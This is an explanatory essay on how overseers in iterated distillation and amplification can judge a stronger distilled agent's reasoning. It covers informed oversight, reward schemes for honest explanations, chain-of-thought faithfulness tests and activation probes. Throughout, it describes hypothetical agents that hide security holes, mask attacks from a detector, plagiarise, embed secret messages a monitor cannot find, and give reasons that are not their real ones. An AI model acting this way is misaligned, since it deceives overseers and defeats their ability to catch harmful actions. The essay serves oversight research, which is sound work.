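# How an overseer can judge the reasoning of a distilled agent more complex than its predecessor

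## The distillation step and the question it raises

Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that people can neither do nor check unaided. Paul Christiano developed it while he was a researcher at OpenAI, because training needs a signal that separates good output from bad, and some tasks lack a practical one. The rules of a board game supply this signal, and a person can supply it when the task is labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks where neither source is available, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. It calls these tasks "beyond human scale" because one person cannot perform them or take in enough of the data to judge an agent that does. People could wait several years to see the results,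 but an agent learns very slowly from such delayed feedback.

Christiano's method strengthens the judge along with the agent. A human works with many copies of an AI agent that people already trust, and this team trains a stronger agent. The stronger agent then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. Here, A is the trusted agent at the start of a round, and D is the distilled agent trained in that round. The human and the copies of A form the overseer, and the copies that inspect D on the human's behalf are the assistants.

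Suppose, as a running example, that a company with thousands of computers wants an agent to decide which software updates to install. Most updates fix bugs, but an update can also open a security hole that lets outsiders into the company's machines. A large update changes more code than any one employee can read. When the agent approves an update, the overseer must tell whether that update opens a hole.

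### One round of training

In the first round, A has to be weak enough for people to vouch for it directly. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018), which covers Christiano's programme, describes a question-answering system with limits on, for example, how long it may reflect, so that its overseer would recognise anything dangerous it could do. In every later round, A is the agent that the previous round produced.

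In the next step, amplification, the human receives a question, such as whether a new version of the payroll program is safe to install, and breaks it into subquestions. One copy of A reports which parts of the program the update changes. Another works out whether any of those parts accepts data from outside the company, and a third works out whether the program checks that data before using it. The human reads their answers and decides whether the new version is safe. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(A) for this composite of the human H and the copies of A. The human never has to read the whole update, because each subquestion can concern a small piece of it.

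Distillation turns the slow team into a single fast agent. The simplest method is imitation, in which D receives the original question and learns to predict the team's final verdict without the subquestions in between. Zhu uses imitation only to get D started, and he accepts that a chain of imitations would lose many important details over a hundred rounds.

He puts more weight on reward from the overseer, or training on approval. D takes an action and the overseer scores it, roughly as a person might on a scale from one to five just after seeing it. Training pushes D towards actions that score well. The overseer judges the action itself, so nobody has to wait for its distant consequences. D also has to explain why it acted as it did, in as much detail as the overseer asks for, and poor answers lower its reward. Zhu argues that such training does not require D to master the nuances of human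 values, since even a crude model of people can predict that they would disapprove of an attempt to manipulate them.

The remaining ingredient is training for robustness. Red teams try to provoke failures by constructing situations in which D would gain from subversion, and D also trains on those situations. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyses a related version in which the overseer estimates the probability that D will cause a catastrophe, and training directly lowers that estimate.

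The choice between imitation and approval affects what the overseer later has to inspect. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one, so approval may teach D more per example and may let D find ideas that no human would have had. But as Hubinger points out, an agent trained to win approval also has a direct incentive to fool the human who gives it, and perhaps to make its workings harder to read; an imitator has less to gain from doing so.

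OpenAI compared the whole process to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by searching many moves ahead and then training its network on the results. The network distils the search, and the improved network makes the next search better. But Go has an external standard, since its rules determine who won. For software updates, the only standard for a good verdict is how the human splits the question and weighs the subanswers, so an overseer's error passes into D without any external standard to correct it.

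### Why D can reason in ways that A never did

If each question splits into k subquestions and every distillation succeeds perfectly, then after n rounds a single answer from the newest agent represents the work of answering kⁿ elementary questions. With five subquestions and six rounds, that is 15,625 elementary questions, but the human who coordinated the sixth round saw only five subanswers at a time. Real training would fall short of this ideal, but the proportions show why the human's share of any inspection has to be small.

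Nothing in the training makes D work through those thousands of elementary questions in order, because imitation constrains D's outputs, and many different computations can produce the same outputs. If D did work through them in order, an inspector could at least follow the same steps. Christiano and colleagues write that training discards the decomposition as a by-product, and that the procedure the agent learns will generally not mirror it. The agent may instead learn heuristics that treat a problem as a whole.

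In the update example, the team asked about changed parts, outside data and checks. After training on many thousands of the team's verdicts, D might combine hundreds of features of an update at once, in ways programmers have no name for. Its verdicts could still match the team's almost every time. An assistant that searched D for the step "does the program check this data?" might not find it.

Christiano and colleagues defend this freedom as important to the method's usefulness, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem whole. Hubinger likewise thinks the method must substantially compress the team's work to compete with ordinary training. Requiring D to reason by explicit decomposition would make its thinking easier to follow, but it would remove much of the reason for distilling.

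The experiments so far bear on this only indirectly. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on five toy problems, including applying a permutation of 64 items up to 64 times and finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written algorithm took the human's place. The agents learned almost as quickly as agents trained on the correct answers, and they needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while the others needed tens of millions of solved problems. Running the decompositions directly as a recursive program was inefficient on every task. It is therefore plausible that the trained networks had found shortcuts, but the comparison measured how well they answered, not how they reached their answers. The agents also learned only by imitation, with no reward from an overseer, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can break up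 messy real-world tasks.

A related idea, HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), does not specify how D reasons. In HCH, a human answers questions with the help of copies of the same human, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without end. Hubinger shows that pure imitation would converge on HCH given unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. Training on approval in general converges instead on a tree in which humans alternate with models that each try to please the human they answer to. Both limits describe only what an ideal D would output. Zhu is explicit that distilled agents are general learned agents with no "HCH-like constraints" on their cognition, and that only the amplified team resembles HCH. He writes that one should roughly expect D to think in ways that HCH would approve of, but admits that he is still confused about what that approval amounts to.

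### The question and the answer

Zhu raises the resulting problem in question 1.2.4 of his FAQ. D's cognition might be much more complex than A's, so "how can we reasonably determine whether we'd approve of its cognition?" He answers that the human operator inspects some aspects of D's cognition, but the assistants do most of the inspection. People trust the assistants' judgments because they trust that the assistants are aligned, meaning that they are really trying to help.

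The wording is Zhu's, but Christiano reviewed earlier drafts and asked for corrections to serious errors. According to a note at the top of the FAQ, he has no major disagreements with the text and endorses it as a reasonable representation of his views, though he would have expressed many small points differently.

D is stronger than its predecessor, A, and a single copy of A might well fail to follow D's reasoning about an update. But the overseer who judges D is a human with many copies of A and far more time than D had. If D approves an update in one second, the overseer might spend an hour on the same update and put a thousand questions to copies of A. Zhu maintains that D ends up stronger than A and much weaker than this amplified A. If he is right, the objection that D is too complex for its predecessor to understand does not apply to the overseer. The overseer might still not understand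 a particular decision of D's, since a team can be more capable than an agent in general and yet lack the one fact that determined the agent's decision.

### What it means to approve of cognition

To approve an action, the overseer only has to look at the update and D's decision to install it, and score the decision. Cognition here means the computation that led D to the decision, whether or not D wrote any of it down. Very different computations can produce the same decision. D might install an update because it traced the changed code and found every input properly checked, or because updates from that supplier nearly always earned approval in training. Or it might have found a security hole and worked out that the overseer would miss it. If the update looks clean, an overseer that scores only the action scores all three the same. But these computations can lead to different behavior later,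 when the reliable supplier ships a bad update or when a hole becomes useful for whatever D is pursuing. Inspecting cognition lets the overseer object before that happens.

The overseer can approve of D's reasoning without sharing it. Zhu tells readers to expect reasoning that is sensible and competent as far as they can tell, but warns them not to expect the assistant to think as they do, reach the conclusions they would reach, or notice everything they find obvious. He acknowledges a risk in relying on their judgment. An agent with no intent to manipulate anyone might lead its operator to almost any conclusion through steps that the operator approves of one at a time. He calls the problem potentially severe but does not think it defeats the proposal, partly because a very capable human assistant could have the same effect.

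The overseer also doesn't have to approve every step of the computation. Hubinger suggests that an overseer might instead verify a simpler property that rules out deception, and he proposes myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, without considering the output's effects. An overseer that could confirm the update agent was myopic would know that D was not leaving holes open to use later, even if much of D's analysis of the code remained obscure. Confirming myopia may be easier than reading every thought in D, though it still requires some insight into how D works.

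### What the answer needs in order to work

Zhu's two sentences give a reason to trust the assistants' motives, but they leave several other requirements unstated. The first is that the overseer needs access to D's reasoning. If D recognised in an update a pattern it had absorbed during training, the overseer needs some evidence of that recognition, from D's own explanations or from tools that examine its internal workings. Zhu describes generating comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary cognition as a major open problem for the programme.

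The assistants must also understand what they receive. A complete record of the computation behind one approved update would be of little use to copies of A that could not connect it to whether an outsider can get in. Splitting the record into pieces helps only if the danger is still visible in the pieces or when the human combines the answers.

The assistants have to report honestly. An assistant that finds a flaw and doesn't report it is worse than no assistant, because the human then installs the update with more confidence. Since the assistants are copies of one agent, if one is disposed to conceal flaws, all of them probably are, and polling more copies would not expose the problem.

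Finally, the inspection has to cover rare cases. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the danger of a model that performs well on its training distribution, the range of cases it meets in training, but behaves unacceptably on some input once it is in use. The update agent could handle ten thousand routine updates correctly, for reasons the overseer has examined and approved, and then let through an unusual one that triggers a part of its reasoning nobody has inspected.

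## What a stronger overseer can still fail to know about an action

Even a far more capable overseer can lack a fact that D based a decision on. In 2016 Christiano described this as the informed oversight problem, which is how to give the overseer everything D knows that bears on whether D's action is good. He assumed that the overseer is smarter than the agent it rates, so the problem would remain even if amplification worked as intended.

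### When the best-rated action is also the best action

Let U(y) be the true value of an action y to the human, and let R(y) be the overseer's rating of it. Training pushes D towards the action with the highest R, while the human wants the one with the highest U. According to the Arbital article *Informed oversight*, these are the same action from D's point of view if R is an "efficient" estimate of U relative to D. This means D cannot use any of its information to predict whether a rating is too high or too low. D then has no better way to raise its expected rating than to choose the action it expects to be most valuable to the human.

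The condition allows the overseer to make mistakes, provided D cannot foresee them. Suppose D has to choose between two new versions of the payroll program, which the overseer rates at 0.9 and 0.8. The version rated 0.9 contains a security hole, and its true value is 0.1. If neither D nor the overseer knows about the hole, D installs the bad version, as the overseer would have. If D has found the hole, it knows that the rating is too high by 0.8, but it still gets a higher reward for installing that version. Over many such choices, training would favour an agent that uses its knowledge to find overrated actions.

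D can easily know things that the overseer does not. The computation that produced an action is evidence about the action, since it includes what D looked at and which alternatives it rejected, but the overseer may see only the result. D also has knowledge from training. After a hundred thousand updates, for example, it may have learned to recognize an odd pattern in code that tends to accompany security holes. The overseer could study the same updates, but Christiano points out that nobody knows how to guarantee that the overseer's explicit methods would capture everything D learned from them.

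D doesn't need to start out with bad intentions. In a later account of the problem, Christiano imagines an agent that defends a computer system, whose owner gives it a high reward whenever the system appears not to have been attacked. The agent can earn that reward by stopping attacks or by hiding them. It could learn to hide them by accident, if some change to the network confused the attack detector and training reinforced that change. The owner might watch every bit crossing the network and learn almost nothing, because the bits look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what they do.

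### Other ways to set the reward

Informed oversight is the hardest part of a wider problem that Christiano, following the researcher Daniel Dewey, calls reward engineering. In this problem, a developer has help from an agent that makes good decisions and is smarter than the one in training. The developer must use that help to compute rewards under which the weaker agent does best by making good decisions too. The direct approach is to rate each action, but some alternatives seem at first to avoid the need for a well-informed judge.

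In one form of imitation, a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell D's output from the overseer's, and D earns reward by fooling it. But if D uses a forbidden shortcut that leaves no obvious trace, the discriminator has as much trouble noticing it as a human judge would. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, raises the same worry about a discriminator less capable than the imitator. The developer can't fix this by showing the discriminator how D reached its output, because that would reveal that the output came from D, which the discriminator is supposed to guess.

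Another alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer the overseer's values from its conduct and then train D on them. This approach has trouble with situations that the overseer never enters. In Christiano's example, a builder always stacks blocks quickly and well, so the builder's conduct gives little evidence of whether a tall, shaky tower is better than a short, stable one. Once the developer turns the inferred values into a formula that scores D's actions, the formula is a direct judge and can lack the same facts as any other direct judge.

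Human ratings are also noisy. If someone separately estimates how happy a person will be in a year with and without one cup of coffee, the noise in the estimates will be much larger than the coffee's effect. Christiano therefore suggests a comparison C(a, a′), which measures how much better action a is than action a′, with C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). Two agents propose a and a′, and are rated C(a, a′) and C(a′, a) respectively. Errors that affect both actions equally tend to cancel, but the comparison doesn't reveal a hidden fact about one of them, so the overseer comparing the two payroll programs would still prefer the one with the hole.

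The overseer can also let D act and watch the short-term results before giving a rating. That would expose an update that crashes the payroll system on its first day, but probably not a security hole that outsiders first exploit a year later.

### Plagiarism and hidden messages

The standard illustration of informed oversight is plagiarism. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda written at MIRI, imagine a system trained to write original novels. The system may be much less intelligent than its human judge, but it can copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. It needs only one book to copy from, while the judge has to consider every book it might have used to rule out copying. If the source is in a library of ten million books, a judge who compares the new novel with a thousand of them, chosen at random, has a one in ten thousand chance of finding it. If someone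 names the source, the judge can quickly settle the question by comparing the two novels.

Taylor et al. add a case in which extra intelligence does not help. One system draws pictures of cats, and another must make sure they carry no secret messages to a third party. An honest picture contains some random fine detail. If the first system replaces that detail with a message encrypted so that only the third party can read it, the second system has no effective way to tell the picture from an honest one. *Informed oversight* mentions a possible remedy, making the first system generate its output in a provably random manner, but adds that this does not seem to carry over to problems much different from this one.

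Taylor et al. also distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when human feedback is expensive. A company that could afford to have a hundred engineers rate every update would have solved the cost problem, but the engineers could still all miss a hole that D had found.

### The oracle model

Christiano also gave a toy model in which one can measure how much harder it is to detect a bad answer than to produce one. In the version here, D and the overseer can both query an oracle F, which maps 100-bit strings to 100-bit strings. Neither can work out F's values without querying it, so the natural measure of effort is the number of queries.

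D receives a 10-bit input x and must give a 100-bit answer y. The answer is good if F(y) begins with x, unless y = F(zxx) for some 80-bit string z, where zxx is z followed by two copies of x. F looks random except that F(F(zxx)) always begins with x. An answer of the form F(zxx) therefore always passes the visible test, although the rules forbid it. Such an answer corresponds to the copied novel, and z to the title of the source.

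An honest D tries strings y until the first 10 bits of F(y) match x, which takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries on average. A cheating D picks any z and returns F(zxx), which takes one query. If D can make only 100 queries per answer, honest search succeeds about 9% of the time, while the shortcut always succeeds.

The overseer sees y and confirms with one query that F(y) begins with x. To find out whether y came from the shortcut, it has to search for a z among 2⁸⁰ candidates, about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A billion queries per answer would cover roughly one candidate in 10¹⁵. General knowledge of F doesn't help. Only about one in a thousand of the strings that pass the visible test for a given x is a shortcut answer, so an overseer that went by the odds would approve y, but those odds don't apply because D did not choose y at random.

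If the overseer can see D's query, it notices at once that the string ends in two copies of x. One more query confirms that the string produces y. The overseer needed only the 80 bits that D already had, without any more intelligence.

Looking at D's computation while it acts may not show the overseer where the action came from. Christiano notes that if a painting program has a component that directs its attention to one existing picture while it paints, the developer can simply report which picture that was. But the program may instead have memorised the picture during training, in which case it looks at nothing when it paints. Similarly, the oracle model has only 1,024 possible inputs, so D could store a shortcut answer for each in about 13 kilobytes and never query F again. The overseer would then receive an empty list of queries, and the evidence would lie in D's parameters or in the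 history of its training. *Informed oversight* points out that an overseer can use D's thought process only if it understands something about how D's mind is built, and calls for a solution that assumes less.

### Paying D to explain itself

D might do the translation itself, since training on approval already requires it to explain its actions. MIRI also considers having D write a report alongside each action, which could identify the novel that D copied or the line of code that contains the security hole. It is hard to find a reward that makes D write such reports when they count against it.

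A developer could give the job to a separate explainer, trained to tell the overseer whatever would most improve its rating of D's action. This avoids any conflict of interest, but the explainer lacks D's knowledge. In the oracle model, the explainer sees y and has to search for z among the same 2⁸⁰ candidates. It can do better only if it can read D's computation, and the developer would then have to explain how it reads it.

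So D has to be its own explainer, and Christiano considered rewarding it for both tasks at once:

reward = rating + λ × informativeness

Informativeness measures how much the explanation improved the overseer's judgment, and λ is its weight. Suppose the rating is 1 if the overseer believes the answer is good after reading the explanation, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that informativeness is 1 if the explanation corrected a mistaken rating, and 0 otherwise. D then has three options in the oracle model.

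| What D does | Reward if λ = 0.5 | Reward if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds an honest answer | 1 | 1 |
| Takes the shortcut and conceals it | 1 | 1 |
| Takes the shortcut and discloses it | 0.5 | 2 |

When λ is below 1, disclosing the shortcut lowers D's reward. Concealing it earns the same reward as an honest answer and takes one query instead of a thousand. When λ is above 1, D earns the most by deliberately taking the shortcut and disclosing it. It would look for actions that seem good but are bad, because those give it the most to explain. When λ is exactly 1, all three options earn the same reward. No value of λ makes honest work earn more than both alternatives, and a different measure of informativeness would move the threshold without removing the conflict. Even without the conflict, explanations would be hard to train, because D has to choose among an enormous number of possible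 texts and the standard for a useful one is complicated.

The developer could also split the reward, so that one part of D chooses actions and receives only the rating, while another part writes explanations and receives only the score for informativeness. The explaining part would gain nothing from protecting the rating, but the acting part would still gain from choosing actions that the explaining part explains badly. If the explaining part discloses one kind of shortcut 90% of the time and another kind only 20%, the acting part receives an average rating of 0.1 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Training therefore moves it towards the second, and may also lead it to store information in a form that the explaining part cannot use. The scheme works only if the explaining part keeps up with everything the acting part learns, and the two rewards do not ensure that.

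In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders tried to remove the conflict by letting the overseer learn from D's explanations. The overseer rates each action before reading its explanation, using all earlier ones, and then rewards the explanation only for information it could not have worked out from what it already had. The first time D takes a shortcut and explains it, D receives 1 for the action and 1 for the explanation. If D repeats the shortcut, the overseer recognises it and D receives nothing, whereas an honest answer still receives 1. Each action is a separate episode in training, so D has no reason to save a good shortcut for later by explaining it poorly now.

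The scheme depends on explanations that apply to more than one case. If D reveals one z, the overseer can reject one answer, but nearly all of the 2⁸⁰ others remain. Revealing the general trick would not be enough, because the overseer in the oracle model already knows that shortcuts have the form F(zxx) and still cannot find z. The overseer can instead change its procedure. Saunders suggests, for example, that it could examine a trace of D's computation for signs associated with a known deceptive strategy. His proposal is therefore partly a way to learn what to look for inside D, and it assumes that someone can inspect D's computation.

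Saunders lists further weaknesses in his scheme. Each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once, which makes D harder to train. D may also learn to carry out a deceptive strategy well before it learns to explain it, and in the meantime the overseer can't tell that anything is wrong. Some deceptive actions may have no explanation that generalises. One could add that the scheme gives D double the reward for the first bad action of each kind, so a developer would want to run it where bad actions do no damage. An update agent, for example, should learn this way on a copy of the company's network.

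Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* instead leaves detection unlikely and raises the penalty as the chance of detection falls. Whether such penalties can work in training is a question about audits. Researchers can measure whether the explanations that present-day models give match their computation, and that work belongs with the methods for reading D. The reward schemes show only that asking for explanations is not enough to ensure that honest ones are rewarded.

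### Refusing what the overseer does not understand

None of this would be necessary if the overseer could give a low rating to any action whose merits it cannot see for itself. The overseer's understanding would then limit D's performance, but the next round of amplification would raise that limit. Christiano has two replies to this proposal.

The overseer usually can't tell which actions it fails to understand. It foresees many of an action's consequences but misses many others, and it can't rule out that one of those is a disaster. The judge of the copied novel understands every sentence in it but may not know that it was copied. The employee who reads the payroll update may follow every line and miss how two of them combine. A rule against mysterious actions would block D's strange-looking actions but let through bad ones that look ordinary.

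The other reply concerns what people would lose by following the rule. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things the system could do for them. Further amplification may not let the overseer catch up, because by the time it can understand why this design is good, D will be proposing better designs for reasons that are even harder to understand. A developer who refused all such designs would fall behind competitors who accepted some.

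As a compromise, the overseer could approve an action it cannot explain if similar actions have turned out well before. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades on that basis. Christiano agrees that the overseer cannot do without this kind of reasoning, but says it brings back the original danger, because a track record includes only the consequences that somebody noticed. For example, the agent that learned to confuse the attack detector would have no bad outcomes on its record.

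A person who chose actions without any AI would also rely on track records and make such mistakes, which raises the question of what D adds. Christiano answers that people who make sophisticated decisions mostly understand why those decisions work. The exceptions are lucky finds and the results of very powerful search, and he considers such search dangerous for the same reason as D. This answer is slightly at odds with his view that nobody can do without track records, but a training process does try far more actions than a person. Suppose that one possible action in ten thousand would fool the overseer. A person who thinks of a hundred actions has about a 1% chance of finding one that would. A training process that tries a million will find about a hundred and reinforce every one that is rated higher than honest work.

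Refusal is therefore a reasonable policy for some decisions, such as those where a mistake would be irreversible and the benefit is small, but it can't replace knowing what D knows. The overseer of the update agent, for example, has to find out whether D recognised a security hole, which requires less than a complete account of how D works. Christiano later called the property that would guarantee this knowledge "universality". An overseer with this property would know at least as much as any computation it was given to inspect.

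## Ways to read the distilled agent's reasoning

To find out whether D recognised a security hole, the overseer can question D, read what D wrote while it worked, examine the numbers inside D's network, or use that network to help form its own judgment. Each method produces an account of D's reasoning, but a false account can be as easy to read as a true one, so developers need ways to check it against D's computation. They usually change something, such as the update, the written reasoning or the network itself, and see whether D's verdict changes as the account implies.

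### Questioning D about its reasons

After D approves an update, the overseer gives it the update, the verdict and a question, and D returns an explanation in words. Zhu's FAQ does not guarantee that these answers match D's cognition, but argues that honesty is probably the easiest way for D to earn its reward, because a false explanation would have to hold up under all the follow-up questions.

Suppose D says it approved the payroll update because the program checks all data from outside the company. The overseer can ask which line performs the check, what happens to a date in the wrong format, and whether the check also covers a new upload form. If D invented the check, its answers will soon conflict with the code. But the program may contain the check even though D approved the update because it came from a reliable supplier. D would then be describing the program accurately, and no question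 about the code would reveal that D gave the wrong reason for its approval.

When an overseer asks the distilled agent, D, why it acted as it did, D may not have the information to answer correctly. D produces its answer with a new computation, which need not repeat the one that led to the action. D has also learned to give reasons that overseers accept, which aren't always the reasons it acted on.

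A developer can test the explanation by changing the factor D named. If the check mattered, D should reject the update without it. If the supplier didn't matter, D should give the same verdict when the developer changes only the supplier's name. Suppose that over 200 updates, removing the check reverses 10 verdicts and changing the supplier's name reverses 120. D's explanations would then be a poor guide to how it decides. Such tests work only for factors the developer thinks of changing. They can also miss a factor when D has two sufficient reasons, because D will still approve the update after the developer removes either one.

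### The written chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They reread this text as they continue, so it can form part of the computation behind the answer, unlike an explanation that D gives afterwards. The overseer or its monitoring model reads the chain of thought for signs that D noticed a security hole or intended to hide one.

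Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The paper has about forty authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the opportunity exists because today's models reason in ordinary language and can't do some difficult tasks without writing the steps down. It adds that developers could lose this access if they change the rewards in training or adopt latent reasoning, in which a model carries intermediate results forward as numbers instead of words.

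Researchers call this text faithful if it matches the reasoning that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect whatever they are worried about. D might describe three checks it really made but leave out the supplier's reputation, which determined its verdict. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work showing that models can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because they omit key factors, and that model families differ sharply in this.

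*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) says that a chain of thought cannot and should not reflect every detail of a computation. The monitor only has to tell whether a given attribute was among the key factors behind the answer. Likewise, the overseer of the update agent needs to know whether D found a hole, but not how D parsed each line.

Researchers can test whether a model uses its chain of thought by editing that chain and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If D gives the same verdict after reading only the first quarter of its reasoning, the rest did not determine that verdict. If someone changes "the program checks this date" to "the program does not check this date" and D still approves the update, D probably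 isn't relying on that step. If D changes its verdict when only the wording changes, the wording affects the verdict in a way that someone reading for the plain meaning would miss. Faithfulness varies with the task as well as the model, so a developer who finds that D relies on its written steps in arithmetic can't assume the same for security reviews.

Editing does not reveal what D left out, so researchers plant a factor and look for it in the text. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answered a multiple-choice question. The researchers then asked it again, but began by saying that a Stanford professor favoured a different option, which they picked at random. They examined the reasoning only where the model switched to the professor's option. They used three sets of multi-step questions and three fairly small models from the Llama and Gemma families.

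A simple version of this test counts the reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. The paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it. A model may also mention a hint that had no influence, so searching the text for the professor can mislead whether or not the search finds a mention. In the update example, a supplier's assurance that the code is safe might lead D to look for a supporting argument, find a valid one and approve the update because of that argument. The written argument would faithfully describe the last stage of D's reasoning. The overseer would still want to know about the assurance, because a similar one might later lead D to an equally persuasive argument for an unsafe update.

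Planted hints also create a counting problem, because the model might have given the same answer without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, and it uses a score that allows for this:

score = min(F / R, 1)

F is the share of successful runs with the hint in which the monitor attributes the result to the hint. R is the smallest share of those runs that must have depended on it. Suppose D passes a test in 40 of 100 runs without a hint and 90 of 100 with one. At least 50 of the 90 successful runs with the hint then depended on it, so R is about 0.56. If the monitor flags 45 of the 90, F is 0.5 and the score is 0.9. Without the correction, the monitor would seem to miss half the cases, although as many as 40 of the 90 runs might have succeeded without the hint. But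 a monitor that flagged every run would score a perfect 1, so a developer would also need to know its false alarm rate.

The researchers apply the score to monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions, or all the messages. A developer can compare the results to find out whether reading D's reasoning adds anything to watching its actions.

Some results are encouraging. *Lie to Me* reviews a comparison in which three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. All three date from late 2024 or early 2025, and the comparison covered only one kind of hint on one multiple-choice benchmark. The paper also cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output. This is a reason to give the overseer D's internal reasoning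 instead of a tidied version.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares an ordinary Gemma model, which writes its text in order, with DiffusionGemma, a version that refines many words of a passage at once. It uses tests that Guan and colleagues published. One kind of test changes the model's input, measures whether its behavior responds, and checks whether a monitor can infer the corresponding change in reasoning. The two models were about equally easy to monitor. DiffusionGemma wrote less on every test, and earlier work had found longer reasoning generally easier to monitor, so its shorter output probably gave it no advantage. Another kind of test had only one public dataset, and DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it, so there was no misbehavior to examine. A model's good behavior in a test gives little evidence of how readable its misbehavior would be.

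### When D has to write its reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports monitoring failures on tasks that a model cannot do without writing. Researchers have placed particular hope in these tasks, because if D has to work through a problem in words, a reader should be able to follow it there. The paper grades cases by how much the model needs its chain of thought. It reports failures at Level 1, where the text has to be monitorable only where the model needs it to arrive at the answer, and at the next level.

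The invented figures below show how a developer might measure this need in the update example.

| Share of updates that D approves | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown supplier | 20% | 20% |
| Well-known supplier | 25% | 80% |

The supplier's name raises approval by 5 percentage points when D answers at once and by 60 points when D writes out its reasoning first, so most of the name's influence depends on the written reasoning. But that reasoning might discuss only the code, for example because the name makes D less strict about what counts as a proper check. In that case, D would need the text to reach its verdict, but a monitor who read all of it would not learn that the supplier's name had affected the result.

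This weakens one way to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists what developers would have to establish first. Leading models must keep writing monitorable reasoning, or another model must translate their reasoning into monitorable text. Developers must also measure what dangerous things a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and show that it cannot cause a catastrophe in a single forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers. Even then, they would know only that dangerous reasoning has to involve the text. The failures at Level 1 suggest that a monitor might not recognise it.

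Distillation weakens the argument further, because the better it works, the more D can do without a chain of thought. A developer could still train D to write out its steps, but D would depend on them less, so they would be weaker evidence of how it decided.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two measures for noticing such a loss early. Legibility is how well a person can follow the text, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer the text contains. Both are easy to run, because any generally capable language model can score them from a prompt. A falling score might mean that D has drifted into private shorthand or begun to skip steps. A high score is less informative, because a clear and complete argument that D made up after deciding would also score well on both measures.

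All these experiments concern models whose reasoning people can still partly follow. The researchers planted the factor, so they knew what influence to look for and could recognise a description of it. Under those conditions the chain of thought gives a monitor some information, but how much depends on the model and the task. If D bases a verdict on hundreds of unnamed features, nobody can plant the relevant factor or say whether a sentence describes it correctly. A good result with hints from a professor is therefore weak evidence about such a model.

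### Internal activations

When D evaluates an update, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers called activations. The overseer can record these whether or not D writes anything down. A reader can't understand them directly, so someone has to build a tool to interpret them.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property. The developer collects several thousand updates, some with known security holes, and records D's activations h on each. Training then finds weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is high for updates with holes and low for the others. A high value on a new update may show that D has detected something that distinguishes unsafe code, even if D approved the update.

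But the probe may have learned a property that merely accompanied the holes, such as the length of the update. It may also detect information in the activations that has no effect on D's verdict. To check whether the information has an effect, the developer can shift the activations along w while D is working. If the verdict stays the same, D probably isn't using that information, at least in that form.

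A probe finds only what the developer thought to label. A feature dictionary, which developers can build without such labels, approximates the activations as a sum of patterns from a very large collection:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern, and nearly all the amounts aᵢ are zero for any one update. People or other models name each pattern by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The overseer gets a list of names that might include "payroll records", "missing check" and "well-known supplier".

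These names are guesses from examples, and the sum leaves out part of h. A developer can replace D's activations with the sum and see whether D's verdicts get worse. If they do, the dictionary lacks something D uses. The developer can also remove a single pattern to test whether its name predicts its effect. Even if the names are correct, the overseer may not understand a step that combines hundreds of patterns.

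Developers can also train a second model to describe D's activations in sentences. This output is the easiest for the human to read, but the second model may write what would be plausible for any payroll update instead of what D's activations contain. To check for this, developers can substitute activations from a different update and see whether the description changes accordingly. They can also have a third model rebuild the activations from the description alone. A close match would show that the description carries the information, but the two models may have learned to use some words differently from the overseer.

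Most of these checks rely on a sample of inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, holds explanations to a stricter standard. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* warns against assuming that a network's unseen behavior resembles its observed behavior, such as assuming that two neurons are correlated in general because they are correlated on 100 inputs. If the connection fails on one input in a thousand, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no failure. ARC calls explanations that avoid such assumptions "mechanistic", though it admits it has no clear definition of the word. Sampling may be enough to find common errors in D's reasoning, but the overseer also has to worry about a single unusual update that a sample could miss.

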